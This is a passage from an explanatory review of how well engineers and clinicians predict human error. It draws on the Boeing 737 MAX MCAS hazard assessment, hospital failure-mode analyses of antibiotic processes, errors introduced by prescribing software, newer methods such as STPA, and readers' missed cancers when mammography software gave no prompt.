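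The field now has more data and newer methods, but *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists scarce high-quality data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's persistent limitations.

Digital control rooms add another uncertainty, because many of the older base rates come from plants with dials and switches. The Halden crews used conventional panels at their own plants but computer screens in the simulator. After some training, any difficulty with the screens did not appear to affect when they started bleed and feed, which is mildly reassuring about replacing dials with screens.

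A computer that also runs the procedure, by reading the instruments and showing the crew which step applies, is a larger change and counts as a decision aid. If it had taken its water levels from the two faulty gauges, it would have indicated that bleed and feed was not yet needed. The crew that overruled the gauges would have had to overrule the computer as well, and the two crews that already had doubts might have found it even easier to carry on.

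## The Boeing 737 MAX: an assumed pilot response that did not occur

Engineers sometimes predict human behaviour by assuming that the operator will respond correctly when a machine fails, without listing possible errors. Boeing's engineers considered what would happen if an automatic function on the 737 MAX wrongly pushed the aircraft's nose down, and assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and stop it. In October 2018 and March 2019, two crews facing this malfunction lost control, and 346 people died.

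The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were retracted, and an angle-of-attack sensor gave a reading above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

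MCAS acted by itself and gave no advice, so it was not a decision aid. The case is relevant because Boeing explicitly predicted how pilots would respond before the aircraft entered service, and because the pilots had to interpret several alerts, which are decision aids.

### How Boeing rated the hazard

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list possible malfunctions and rate the severity of each. The rating determines how rare the malfunction has to be. After the accidents, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed Boeing's assessment and reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had rated "uncommanded MCAS" as "major" in normal flight, including the case in which MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could.

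Boeing worked under guidance from 1988. The current version, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, defines the three most serious ratings as follows:

| Rating | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant increase in the crew's workload, or significant loss of safety margin | About 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | So much workload that the crew cannot be relied on to do their tasks fully or accurately | About 1 in 10 million flight hours |
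| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion flight hours, and never from a single failure |

An engineer cannot choose between these ratings without predicting how well the crew will cope. The choice also affects the design. One faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, which would be unacceptable if the hazard were rated catastrophic but is not prohibited if it is rated major.

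Boeing told the NTSB that it had relied on four assumptions, among others:

1. Pilots will readily recognise the unwanted movement and can counter it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
2. Countering it will not take exceptional skill or strength.
3. Pilots will act immediately to relieve the extra force on the control column, for example by re-trimming.
4. Pilots will follow the emergency procedure they have memorised.

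Boeing used these assumptions, which were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance, for flight-control hazards on all its models. The weakness was therefore in the certification process as well as in Boeing's analysis of one system.

Boeing did not state a human error probability, but the rating implied a very low one. Suppose the malfunction occurs at the highest rate in the table for a major hazard, and the aircraft crashes whenever the crew responds wrongly. Such crashes would be limited to one in a billion flight hours only if no more than 1 crew in 10,000 responded wrongly. At that error rate, two crashes would be expected in 20,000 malfunctions, or two billion flight hours.

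### A simulator test without the other alerts

Boeing checked its prediction with pilots in an engineering simulator. The engineers moved the stabiliser at the same rate, and for the same length of time, as MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the control column getting heavier. In March 2016, after Boeing decided to revise MCAS for slower flight, pilots evaluated the hazard again in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept its hazard rating.

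Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to test the response to uncommanded MCAS activation, whatever the cause. It therefore did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which would have produced additional symptoms. On the real flights, the sensor's false reading also activated the stick shaker, which vibrates the captain's control column to warn that the aircraft is close to a stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings fell below the first officer's, and alerts indicated that the two sets of readings disagreed.

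These extra symptoms made the diagnosis harder because they suggested other problems, each with its own checklist. One of them, the stick shaker, was also a false stall warning. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, which was the wrong response here because MCAS was already pushing the nose too low.

The pilots in the simulator had only one problem to recognise. Even perfect responses from all of them would have been weak evidence of how a crew would handle all these symptoms just after take-off. Developers of a decision aid could make the same mistake by testing each alert separately. In the invented kidney-alert system, for example, one wrong blood result might trigger warnings about five of the patient's drugs at once, and a doctor may handle these badly even after responding well to a single warning.

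### Three crews with the same fault

The NTSB compared the two accidents with the Lion Air aircraft's second-to-last flight, which had a different crew. On all three flights, the left angle-of-attack sensor read much higher than the right, and the stick shaker and the disagreement alerts were active. The memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser includes using two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor.

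| | Previous Lion Air flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| Response with the trim switches | Countered several MCAS inputs | Countered more than 20 inputs, but not the last few in full | Partly countered the first input and fully countered the second |
| Use of the cutout switches | Switched the motor off, then on, then off for the rest of the flight | None mentioned | Switched the motor off, but it was apparently on again about 32 seconds before the crash |
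| Outcome | Landed safely | 189 people died | 157 people died |

All three crews used the trim switches to counter the movement, as Boeing had predicted, but none went straight to the runaway-stabiliser procedure. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise "continuous" nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. On these flights, the movement stopped when the pilots trimmed and started again five seconds later. This may have made it look like a nuisance they could manage rather than a failure they had to shut off.

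The previous Lion Air crew regained control of the same aircraft with the same fault, but it did not respond as Boeing had assumed either. It noticed the automatic trimming only after countering it several times, and the captain turned the motor back on once before leaving it off. The crew also worked through three checklists, two of them for the airspeed and altitude problems. One crew's recovery does not show that Boeing could count on every crew to recover.

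The Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches, but while the aircraft was still out of trim. The switches also disconnect the pilots' electric trim, so the crew had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. An analyst using the Human Error Template could have entered this as a task done "too early", since the crew would have been better off trimming fully before cutting the power.

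On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the symptoms of a false angle-of-attack reading. It told pilots to use the existing procedure and leave the motor off for the rest of the flight. The FAA was in effect making a second prediction, that crews with better instructions would respond correctly. Four months later the Ethiopian crew followed part of the procedure and still crashed. The crash is good evidence that the new instructions were not a sufficient safeguard, although one flight cannot show how much they helped in general.

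Three flights are too few to give a reliable error rate, especially since investigators examined them because two had crashed. Other crews may have handled a similar fault without attracting attention, but thousands would have to have done so for the true failure rate to be close to 1 in 10,000. The NTSB, which worked from the preliminary accident reports, noted that training, operations and the pilots' earlier experience can also affect how a crew responds.

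### A listed hazard with missing conditions

Boeing's analysis included uncommanded MCAS activation but rated it incorrectly. The analysis left out pilot error because Boeing assumed pilots would respond correctly and did not ask how they might fail to do so. It also left out the multiple alerts that made this failure much more likely.

Any trained analyst using a standard error taxonomy could have identified the first missing item in a few minutes. The runaway-stabiliser procedure includes the step "move the cutout switches", and the first error mode in the Human Error Template is failing to do the task. But an analyst who imagined a quiet cockpit with an obviously spinning trim wheel would probably have rated this error as unlikely, just as Boeing did. To predict it properly, the analyst also needed to work out what other effects a faulty sensor would have in the cockpit.

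The NTSB reached a similar conclusion. It found that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots' responses.

Specialists had known about this effect for years. In 1996 an FAA team reported that the variety of secondary warnings in some aircraft could make it hard for a crew to identify the primary failure. In 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic after its airspeed probes became blocked, and French investigators found that the successive failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose the problem. FAA rules also required alerts to be understandable when several appeared together. Boeing could have traced the consequences of a failed sensor through ordinary engineering work, without foreseeing the accidents, although the relevant findings are easier to pick out after an accident than before one.

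Regulators and manufacturers also knew that their methods were poor. In 2002 a joint FAA-industry study found that no available method could estimate the probability of human error with a particular design, and that existing qualitative methods were not "very satisfactory". It called for better ways to validate assumptions about how people respond to failures. In a 2006 safety report, the NTSB expressed concern about safety assessments that left out failures in the interaction between people and systems.

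By 2019 the NTSB thought more rigorous, validated methods probably existed. The evidence is mixed, because the landing studies involved no malfunctions and the nuclear analysts often underestimated the hardest actions.

### The FAA's revised rule and guidance

In September 2019, the NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations. These included developing robust tools for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures (A-19-13), and writing those tools into the certification rules and re-examining the assumptions that the FAA's guidance allowed (A-19-14).

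The FAA has since revised its main rule on safety assessments, but mostly for other reasons. *System Safety Assessments* (2024) deals largely with hidden failures that can become dangerous in combination with a second failure. It lists four NTSB recommendations that it addresses, which do not include A-19-13 or A-19-14. One change that does concern the crew requires aircraft systems to give pilots the information they need to take corrective action "in a timely manner". Boeing and the Canadian and Brazilian regulators had requested that wording.

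The accompanying guidance applies when a manufacturer relies on a crew's response to show that a design is safe. The FAA now asks the manufacturer to verify that the system provides the expected indications, that crews will recognise them, and that crews can reasonably be expected to act successfully and in time. The manufacturer should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and consider what happens if the crew does the wrong thing or nothing. In complex situations, it may need to confirm the specialists' view in a simulator or in flight.

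This would have been a better basis for assessing MCAS than the four assumptions, because Boeing would have had to justify its claim that pilots would recognise the problem. But the guidance leaves a lot to judgement. Manufacturers are expected to consider "the complexity of the situation", but this part of the guidance does not specifically require them to reproduce every alert that the same fault would cause. Once a manufacturer judges the indications recognisable and the workload acceptable, it may assume that the crew will act satisfactorily, which makes the chance of error zero in the calculation.

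The FAA does not ask for a more realistic number because it does not think it is feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Given the nuclear results, this caution is reasonable. But when engineers leave the number out and treat an error as impossible, they in effect give it a probability of zero in the safety case, which is very optimistic.

Work on this problem continues. The FAA's *Flight Deck/Maintenance/System Integration Human Factors Research Program* has produced a literature review on how airline pilots respond to multiple alerts. The European aviation regulator EASA has proposed a structured method for validating assumptions about crew behaviour, according to FlightGlobal's *EASA demands rigour in crew behaviour assumptions during aircraft certification*. The method covers how a crew recognises and diagnoses a failure, according to ifairworthy's *Human Factors Consideration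 in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments*. A European standards group has been drafting a report on human considerations in hazard assessments, with a target date of June 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-63 SG-2* page.

### The industry's method for predicting crew errors

The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, reviewed the official reports on the MAX and recommended that the industry create a method for analysing crew errors. GAMA published one the following year in *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024). Manufacturers do not have to use it.

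In this method, a team analyzes the task and then applies an error taxonomy, such as SHERPA or the Human Error Template, to the analysis. Together, the team's members should know about human factors, flying, system design and system safety. For each credible error, the team describes what would happen without safeguards and rates the severity on the FAA's scale. It then rates the severity again with safeguards included, such as an alert that reveals the error or a second pilot who notices it. If an error made in normal conditions is still rated worse than "major", the team usually has to improve the design.

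GAMA tells teams not to use the taxonomies' likelihood ratings and to assume that no validated method can reliably predict the probability of a crew error. The landing studies support this advice.

The method would have made the danger in the MAX harder to miss. A team using it would have had to write down what happens if the crew does not use the cutout switches, which, without safeguards, is a crash. GAMA says that an error which safeguards reduce from "catastrophic" to "major" deserves particular attention, so the team would have had to look closely at whatever was supposed to prevent the crash.

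But the team could still have come back down to Boeing's rating of "major" by counting the spinning trim wheel and the second pilot as effective safeguards. This would have relied on the same assumption that pilots would notice and respond. GAMA asks for evidence that a safeguard will work in the time available, but that evidence might have been the same simulator test.

The method also has a gap in the kind of case that prompted it. GAMA recommends no acceptable level of severity for errors made while responding to a failure, because the failure is already dangerous. It instead refers manufacturers to the FAA's general requirement to minimise crew errors. This is understandable, since a crew's mistake cannot make a hazardous failure less than hazardous. But manufacturers could use a limit on how much worse the crew's error makes the outcome, and a jump from "major" to "catastrophic" would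 be an obvious place to set it.

### Testing with three to five crews

Simulator tests can expose assumptions that analysts on a team share. EASA's *CS-25 Amdt 28* requires cockpit equipment to help crews manage the errors that can reasonably be expected in service, and its guidance, AMC 25.1302, covers tests in which crews fly realistic scenarios. EASA's definition of a design-related performance problem includes hesitation, doubt and difficulty finding information, as well as errors. This broad definition is useful in a small test, because a crew that takes two minutes to identify a failure can reveal a poor design even if it recovers.

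GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) suggests using three to five crews. GAMA wrote the paper because regulators already asked for representative pilots but gave little detail on how to choose them. The paper recommends including some pilots with close to the minimum flying hours and, where practical, others with more than 3,000. Test pilots who helped design the system or write the scenario should not take part, because they know too much about what to expect. Training beforehand should not emphasize one alert so much that crews start waiting for it.

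These precautions address a real weakness in relying on a manufacturer's own test pilots, but they would not have corrected the main fault in Boeing's test, its scenario. The test presented only a moving stabiliser, so even with thirty airline pilots, Boeing would have learned very little about how pilots would respond to a false stall warning combined with disagreeing instruments.

Testing even a few crews can reveal a serious problem if the scenario is realistic. If half of all crews would respond wrongly, a test with three crews has an 88% chance of including at least one that does, and a test with five has a 97% chance. No crew on the three MAX flights responded immediately as Boeing had assumed, so a small test that included the faulty sensor would quite likely have revealed the difficulty before the aircraft entered service.

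As at Halden, this is too few crews to show that a response is reliable. To confirm with 95% confidence the 1-in-10,000 failure rate implied by Boeing's rating, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. No manufacturer will run that many. When a single wrong response could destroy the aircraft, it is therefore safer to change the design so that one faulty sensor cannot create the emergency.

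## Hospital failure-mode tables: agreement between teams and match with incidents

Hospital teams that use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) rate hazards in advance, as Boeing's engineers did, but the raters usually do the work they are rating. They draw a flowchart of a process, agree on how each step could fail and why, and score each failure for severity, occurrence (how often they expect it) and detectability (how hard it is to notice). They multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number.

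*Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) describes eight such analyses in the children's department of a Finnish hospital. Teams of three to six people spent two to four hours on each and had to agree on every score. One team listed seven possible failures of a new electronic record system for intensive care, and another listed six for smart infusion pumps. Staff had proposed 19 topics, but participants had no time to examine seven of them. The study tested whether staff could use the method and did not check whether they had found the right failures.

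The two rows below apply the method to the invented kidney alert. The scores are also invented, but the occurrence scores follow the ten-point scale that two hospital teams used in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010).

| Failure | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor dismisses a valid alert unread | Most alerts are needless | Dose is too high, but the pharmacist usually corrects it | 6 | 8 (1 in 8) | 4 | 192 |
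| Software shows no alert because it uses an old kidney result | Delayed link to the laboratory | Overdose continues for days and damages the kidneys | 8 | 3 (1 in 15,000) | 8 | 192 |

Both failures score 192, although one is a common nuisance that a pharmacist usually catches and the other is a rare injury that goes unnoticed. They also need different remedies, such as cutting needless alerts for the first and checking the age of the blood result for the second.

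### Why multiplying the scores misleads

The scores are ranks, so they show which of two failures is worse but not by how much. On Shebl's scale, a failure scored 5 is about 37 times as likely as one scored 3 (1 in 400 compared with 1 in 15,000), while a failure scored 8 is only two and a half times as likely as one scored 7. In the table, the first failure is 1,875 times as likely as the second, but its occurrence score is less than three times as high.

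Small changes in scores can also reorder the list. If the team raised the occurrence score of each failure by one point, the first failure would score 216 and the second 256. The second would move ahead only because its other two scores have a larger product.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes further problems that an engineer, Bowles, had identified. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different numbers, and 24 of them produce 60. In 2001 the US Veterans Administration introduced a hospital version with four-point scales, in which the team considers detectability only for failures that seem to need action. This simplifies the scoring, but the scores are still ranks.

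### Two teams analyse the same antibiotics

Shebl and colleagues recruited one team from each of two teaching hospitals in the same English trust. Both teams analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing if the dose is wrong. The teams described much the same steps but predicted different failures.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
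|---|---|---|
| Failures listed | 50 | 50 |
| Failures also on the other team's list | 17 | 17 |
| Range of risk priority numbers | 12–168 | 32–576 |
| Total score for the 17 shared failures | 1,165 | 4,518 |
| Failures scoring 168 or more | 3 | 34 |

The two teams listed 83 different failures, and 17 of these (20%) were on both lists. Each team found only about a third of the failures on the other's list. Shebl gives the overlap as 17%, but that calculation counts every shared failure twice in the total.

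The two teams' top five failures had nothing in common, so Team 2 wasn't just scoring more harshly, which could have left the failures in the same order. Team 1's top five included unclear changes to a prescription and failure to check kidney function, while Team 2's included doses given at the wrong time and slow laboratory results. A hospital with money to fix five problems would have fixed a different five depending on which team it had asked.

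For some failures, the teams disagreed about frequency as much as the nuclear analysts did. Team 1 expected a nurse to give a dose at the wrong time once every six to twelve months, and Team 2 expected it every three or four days. Leaving out detectability reduced Team 2's total for all its failures from 3.2 times Team 1's to 1.7 times, but the difference was still statistically significant.

Some of the disagreement may come from who took part. Team 1 had a laboratory manager and treated laboratory analysis as a separate step, whereas Team 2 had four pharmacists and included two pharmacy reviews. With only two teams, Shebl could not measure how much membership mattered. The results are still a good reason not to compare scores from different teams. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*, a 2026 report on radiotherapy training, also warns against such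 comparisons.

### Predicted failures and incident reports

Shebl and colleagues then compared the tables with three years of reports in the trust's incident database. Twenty-two reports concerned the kinds of treatment the teams had analysed, and the tables included the type of failure described in 13 of them (59%). Of the other nine, seven described omitted doses and two described prescriptions for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein.

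Both teams missed omitted doses, which is surprising because omission is among the most basic error modes. One team's flowchart even included the step "give drug", and an analyst using SHERPA or the Human Error Template would have asked what happens if the nurse skips it. The FMEA teams relied on their own experience to think of failures, so a hospital could improve the method cheaply by giving its team a short list of error modes to check at every step.

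The hit rate also depends on how strictly the researchers match failures with incidents. Team 2 listed "delays in giving following doses" while staff wait for a blood result. If the researchers had counted an omitted dose as a very long delay, the teams would have foreseen 20 of the 22 incidents. The stricter count is more useful to a designer, though, because forgetting a dose and waiting for the laboratory need different remedies.

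The reports went back to January 2006, before the teams met, so the test was not blind and members could have known about some of the incidents. The teams still overlooked omissions, which their own colleagues had been reporting, and this counts more against the method than it would have in a blind test.

The teams' severity and frequency scores did not correlate significantly with those in the incident reports. (The 2012 article gives the correlations as 0.42 and 0.77, but Shebl's thesis lists these as the p-values and gives the correlations as −0.17 and −0.09.) The severity scores differed partly because the teams tended to imagine the worst outcome, while staff reporting an incident knew what had happened to the patient and described no harm or minor harm.

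### Why incident reports are a weak yardstick

Staff do not report most errors. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which reporting systems captured about 6% of the harmful events that researchers found by reading patients' records. In another study, spontaneous reports identified 1% of prescribing errors. Nurses' estimates of the share of medication errors that get reported range from 25% to 63%.

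Whether a prediction looks right can depend on the reporting rate, which the database does not show. Both teams expected a doctor to prescribe the wrong dose about once a week, or 156 times in three years, but the database contained two such reports. If staff report 1% of prescribing errors, 156 errors would produce one or two reports, so the teams could have been right. At a rate of 25%, two reports would mean about eight errors, and the teams' estimate would be almost 20 times too high.

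Incident reports cannot show that a predicted failure was a false alarm, because a failure that nobody reported may still happen every day. They are better evidence of misses, since one reliable report is enough to show that a table left out a failure. But they probably over-represent errors that leave a visible trace. A missed dose can leave a gap on the patient's drug chart, while a doctor who misreads a blood result may never find out.

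### Predicted frequencies and measurements on the ward

Shebl got a better measure of frequency by following 221 blood tests from 109 patients over 26 days. She checked laboratory records and drug charts for some of the monitoring failures the teams had predicted.

| Failure | Predicted rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory does not phone the ward about a toxic level | At least 50% | 3 of 6 (50%) |
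| Request form lacks the timing needed to interpret the result | At least 50% (one team), 12.5% (the other) | 10 of 45 (22%) |
| Doctor does not receive or look up the result | 5% and 12.5% | 9 of 68 (13%) |
| Doctor does not act on a result because of difficulty interpreting it | 0.007% and 12.5% | 3 of 45 (7%) |
| Drug chart has no monitoring guidelines | 0.007% | 10 of 68 (15%) |

The predictions of common failures were quite good, mostly within a factor of about two or three. The two predictions of very rare failures were badly wrong, so low probabilities deserve distrust here, as they do in the nuclear estimates. One team expected charts to lack guidelines once in 15,000 cases, but this happened about 2,200 times as often.

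The measurements are rough, however. The first is based on six test results, and three of the 45 cases in the fourth row came from the same patient. Shebl also assumed that a doctor had not seen a result if nobody had written it on the drug chart, although the doctor could have read it on a computer. The teams already worked with the process, an advantage that a team assessing a new decision aid would lack.

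Comparisons like this are uncommon in the hospital literature. Färlin‐Helin and colleagues note that FMEA studies usually recommend changes but seldom report that failures became less frequent. Even a reported drop would not show that the team had listed the right failures, because staff might improve for other reasons.

### Errors after a hospital installed prescribing software

Both of Shebl's teams recommended electronic prescribing and barcodes, which could prevent illegible prescriptions and mix-ups between patients. But these systems also create new errors. The best-known early evidence is *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (2005), by Koppel, Metlay and colleagues. They studied a 750-bed American teaching hospital that had used a widely used prescribing system since 1997. After interviewing staff, watching them work and surveying 261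 junior doctors, they identified 22 ways the system made medication errors more likely.

The researchers did not compare their findings with an earlier forecast, so the findings can only be used to test in retrospect what a step-by-step table could have included.

| Problem | Doctors reporting it in the past three months | Could a table have listed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty telling which patient an order was for | 55% | Yes, as "wrong object" when selecting the patient |
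| Delay of several hours in cancelling a drug | 51% | Yes, if cancelling the old order was a separate step |
| Uncertainty about a patient's drugs, which were spread over several screens | 72% | Yes, as "retrieval incomplete", though the analyst would need to see how many screens it took |
| Using the screen to find a low dose of an unfamiliar drug | 73% | Only if the analyst knew that doctors treated a stock list as medical advice |
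| Gap in antibiotic treatment because of late reapproval | 83% | Only if the analysis covered paper charts as well as the computer |

Each of the first three problems involves one user at one step. An analyst could have found them by using the screens for an hour with a list of error modes. Viewing one patient's drugs could take 20 screens, and the patient's name did not appear on all of them.

The last two are harder to predict because each part of the process worked as someone had intended. The screen showed the tablet sizes the pharmacy stocked. If it stocked 10 mg tablets of a drug whose usual dose was 20 or 30 mg, some doctors took 10 mg for the usual or lowest effective dose. For antibiotics, staff put a renewal reminder on the patient's paper chart, but the doctors were ordering drugs on the computer and missed it. A team that listed this failure as "doctor ignores reminder" would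 have proposed a brighter sticker instead of moving the reminder to the screen, where it needed to be.

Some other problems came from workarounds. The system warned about allergies only after a doctor had ordered the drug. Some doctors scrolled past the warning and left the check to the pharmacist. Nurses had to stop their drug round and find a computer to record each dose, so they put off recording up to 60% of doses. An analyst could have listed "recorded late" as an error, but one working from the official procedure would probably have rated it occasional when it was routine.

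Ross Koppel and another group of researchers found more workarounds in a 2008 study of barcode systems at five hospitals. A nurse is supposed to scan the patient's wristband and then the drug, so that the computer can confirm that they match. Some wristbands were missing or unreadable, so nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes to carts, door frames and other objects. A failure-mode table might include "nurse scans the wrong patient", but it would be less likely to include a nurse scanning the right barcode away from the patient, after which the computer confirms a match even though nobody has scanned the wristband.

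Koppel and colleagues write in their abstract that three quarters of the doctors reported each risk, and that this indicates the risks occurred weekly or more often. But in their table of eight problems, the share of doctors who encountered one at least a few times a week ranged from 22% to 55%. Most of the questions also measured difficulties and delays, not wrong drugs reaching patients. Carolyn Clancy, who then led the US government's health-research agency, cautioned in *Patient Safety/Quality* that the study covered one hospital and one product. The study also did not compare the software with paper prescribing, so it cannot show whether the software caused more errors than it prevented.

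Later research suggests that such software can reduce errors overall while adding new ones. In 2012 Johanna Westbrook and colleagues reported that prescribing errors fell by more than half on wards at two Australian hospitals after they introduced electronic prescribing. About a third of the remaining errors were related to the new systems, and the two products led to different types of error. A table made for one product may therefore be a poor forecast for another. Koppel (2005), in *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems*, recommended that hospitals keep shadowing, interviewing and surveying staff after installation. Doing so would have revealed the problem with the antibiotic stickers within weeks.

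### STPA and failures between the steps

Critics of step-by-step tables argue that serious failures often arise from interactions, as the antibiotic gaps did. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one proposed remedy. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas explain it in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). The analyst first draws a diagram of who controls what, including the commands each person or machine gives and the feedback each receives. The analyst then considers four ways in which each command could be unsafe. The handbook applies them to an aircraft's automatic brakes, and they fit the prescribing errors equally well:

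| How the command is unsafe | Aircraft brakes | Drug order |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Brakes do not engage on landing | Doctor does not renew an antibiotic |
| Given when it is harmful | Brakes engage during a normal take-off | Doctor orders a new dose while the old order is still active |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Brakes engage too late after touchdown | Doctor enters an order for "tomorrow" after midnight, so it arrives a day late |
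| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Brakes release before the aircraft has slowed enough | Drugs for a cancelled procedure continue |

These four categories are similar to ordinary error modes such as "omitted" and "mistimed". STPA adds more through its diagram and its next step, in which the analyst looks for reasons someone would give the unsafe command. For the antibiotic, the analyst would ask how the doctor learns that approval is about to run out. The diagram would show a reminder going to the paper chart and a doctor looking at a screen. An analyst can start with a rough diagram before engineers have settled the design, so the method suits a decision aid that nobody has used yet.

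This is a plausible case for STPA, but it relies on errors that researchers had already found. Two other methods also look beyond single steps. In Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork Broken Links (EAST-BL), the analyst maps the connections between people, tasks and information, then considers what would happen if each one broke. In the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System (Net-HARMS), the analyst lists risks for each task and looks for "emergent" risks, which arise when other risks interact. For example, a doctor might skip the allergy check, expecting a pharmacist to do it, while the pharmacist assumes the software has done it.

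### How well the newer methods performed

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) compared the three methods in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*. Participants used them on two occasions, so the researchers could measure whether people reached the same conclusions both times, as well as whether they found the right risks. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

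Hulme, in *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS*, reports a similarly weak to moderate result for that method using the Matthews correlation coefficient, an alternative to the sensitivity index. With H, M, FA and CR again standing for hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections,

MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) / √[(H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)]

An analyst who guesses scores about 0 on this coefficient, and a perfect analyst scores 1. The first kidney-alert forecast, with 8 hits, 2 misses, 4 false alarms and 26 correct rejections, scores 0.63. Unlike the sensitivity index, the coefficient depends on the share of predictions that were right, so padding a list with unlikely errors lowers the score.

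STPA did better in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023), with the highest hit rate of four methods and the second-lowest false-alarm rate. But each method had only one analyst, so the researchers could not separate the quality of the method from the skill of the analyst. Given how much analysts differed in the landing and nuclear studies, this is very weak evidence that STPA is the better method.

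Using several analysts may help more than changing the method, as the pooled Net-HARMS analyses of Dallat and colleagues suggested. Pooling would also have given Shebl's teams a table of 83 failures instead of 50, but the table would still have left out omitted doses, which both teams had overlooked.

None of these tests of the newer methods compared predictions with later accidents or errors. McCormack and colleagues used an invented work system and scored each method against a benchmark analysis, so their test has the same weakness as Dallat and colleagues' comparison with experts. Both hospital teams that analysed the antibiotic process overlooked omitted doses, the most commonly reported error. If an expert had also overlooked them, an analyst's prediction of omitted doses would have been scored as a false alarm.

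## Computer prompts in mammography: effects on readers' errors

Breast screening researchers can test predictions about human error without relying on an expert's opinion, because a biopsy or a later screening reveals which women had cancer. They can count how many cancers readers miss with and without a decision aid.

In screening, a radiologist or other trained reader examines X-ray images of the breasts (mammograms) and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. From the late 1990s, some readers used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on the images. These marks are called prompts, and the reader decides whether a marked area looks like cancer.

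### The prediction on the label

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an early system, the ImageChecker, in June 1998. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, it was meant to help radiologists in "minimizing observational oversights". The FDA (1998) explained the expected benefit in a press office paper for staff answering questions from the public. For every 80 cancers that routine screening found, readers missed an estimated 20. They had overlooked the signs in about half of those, and in the other half the signs looked benign. In studies of the software, detection rose from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88, which would mean finding most of the overlooked cancers.

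Readers were supposed to examine the images in the usual way first, then turn on the prompts and look again at the marked areas. If they did, they could dismiss a false prompt after a second look, and a missing prompt would do no harm because they had already searched the whole image. According to *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013), the manufacturer's label stated that "the potential for missed lesions is not increased" when readers use the system as instructed.

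The label also included a warning, quoted in *Computer Aided Detection* by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, that a user "should not be dissuaded from working up a finding" just because the software has not marked it. So the manufacturer had anticipated the kind of error that later caused concern. But like Boeing, it assumed that users would follow the instructions and treated the added risk as zero.

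### Cancers that the software did not mark

In a British trial, 50 readers examined 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with the ImageChecker's prompts and once without. On average, the prompts did not significantly change how many cancers or how many healthy women the readers recalled.

Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and Peter Ayton, of City University London, wanted to know how often readers make mistakes when the software does. The trial included only about 16 cancers on which the software had failed, so they ran an experiment with a new set of 60 cases, reported in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004). Half the cases were cancers, and the software had failed on 20 of those 30. Twenty readers from the trial examined the set with prompts and recalled only 52%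 of the cancers, a lower figure than the researchers had expected. To find out whether the cancers were just difficult, they gave the same cases without prompts to 19 other readers, who recalled 68%.

| Cases | Correct decisions with prompts | Correct decisions without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers that the software marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with prompts only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
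| 9 cancers with no prompts | 21% | 46% |
| 12 normal cases with prompts | 92% | 87% |
| 18 normal cases with no prompts | 94% | 88% |

After consulting six experienced readers, the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on a mammogram. When these six were excluded, readers using the software recalled 33% of the cancers it had not prompted, while readers without it recalled 54% of the same cancers.

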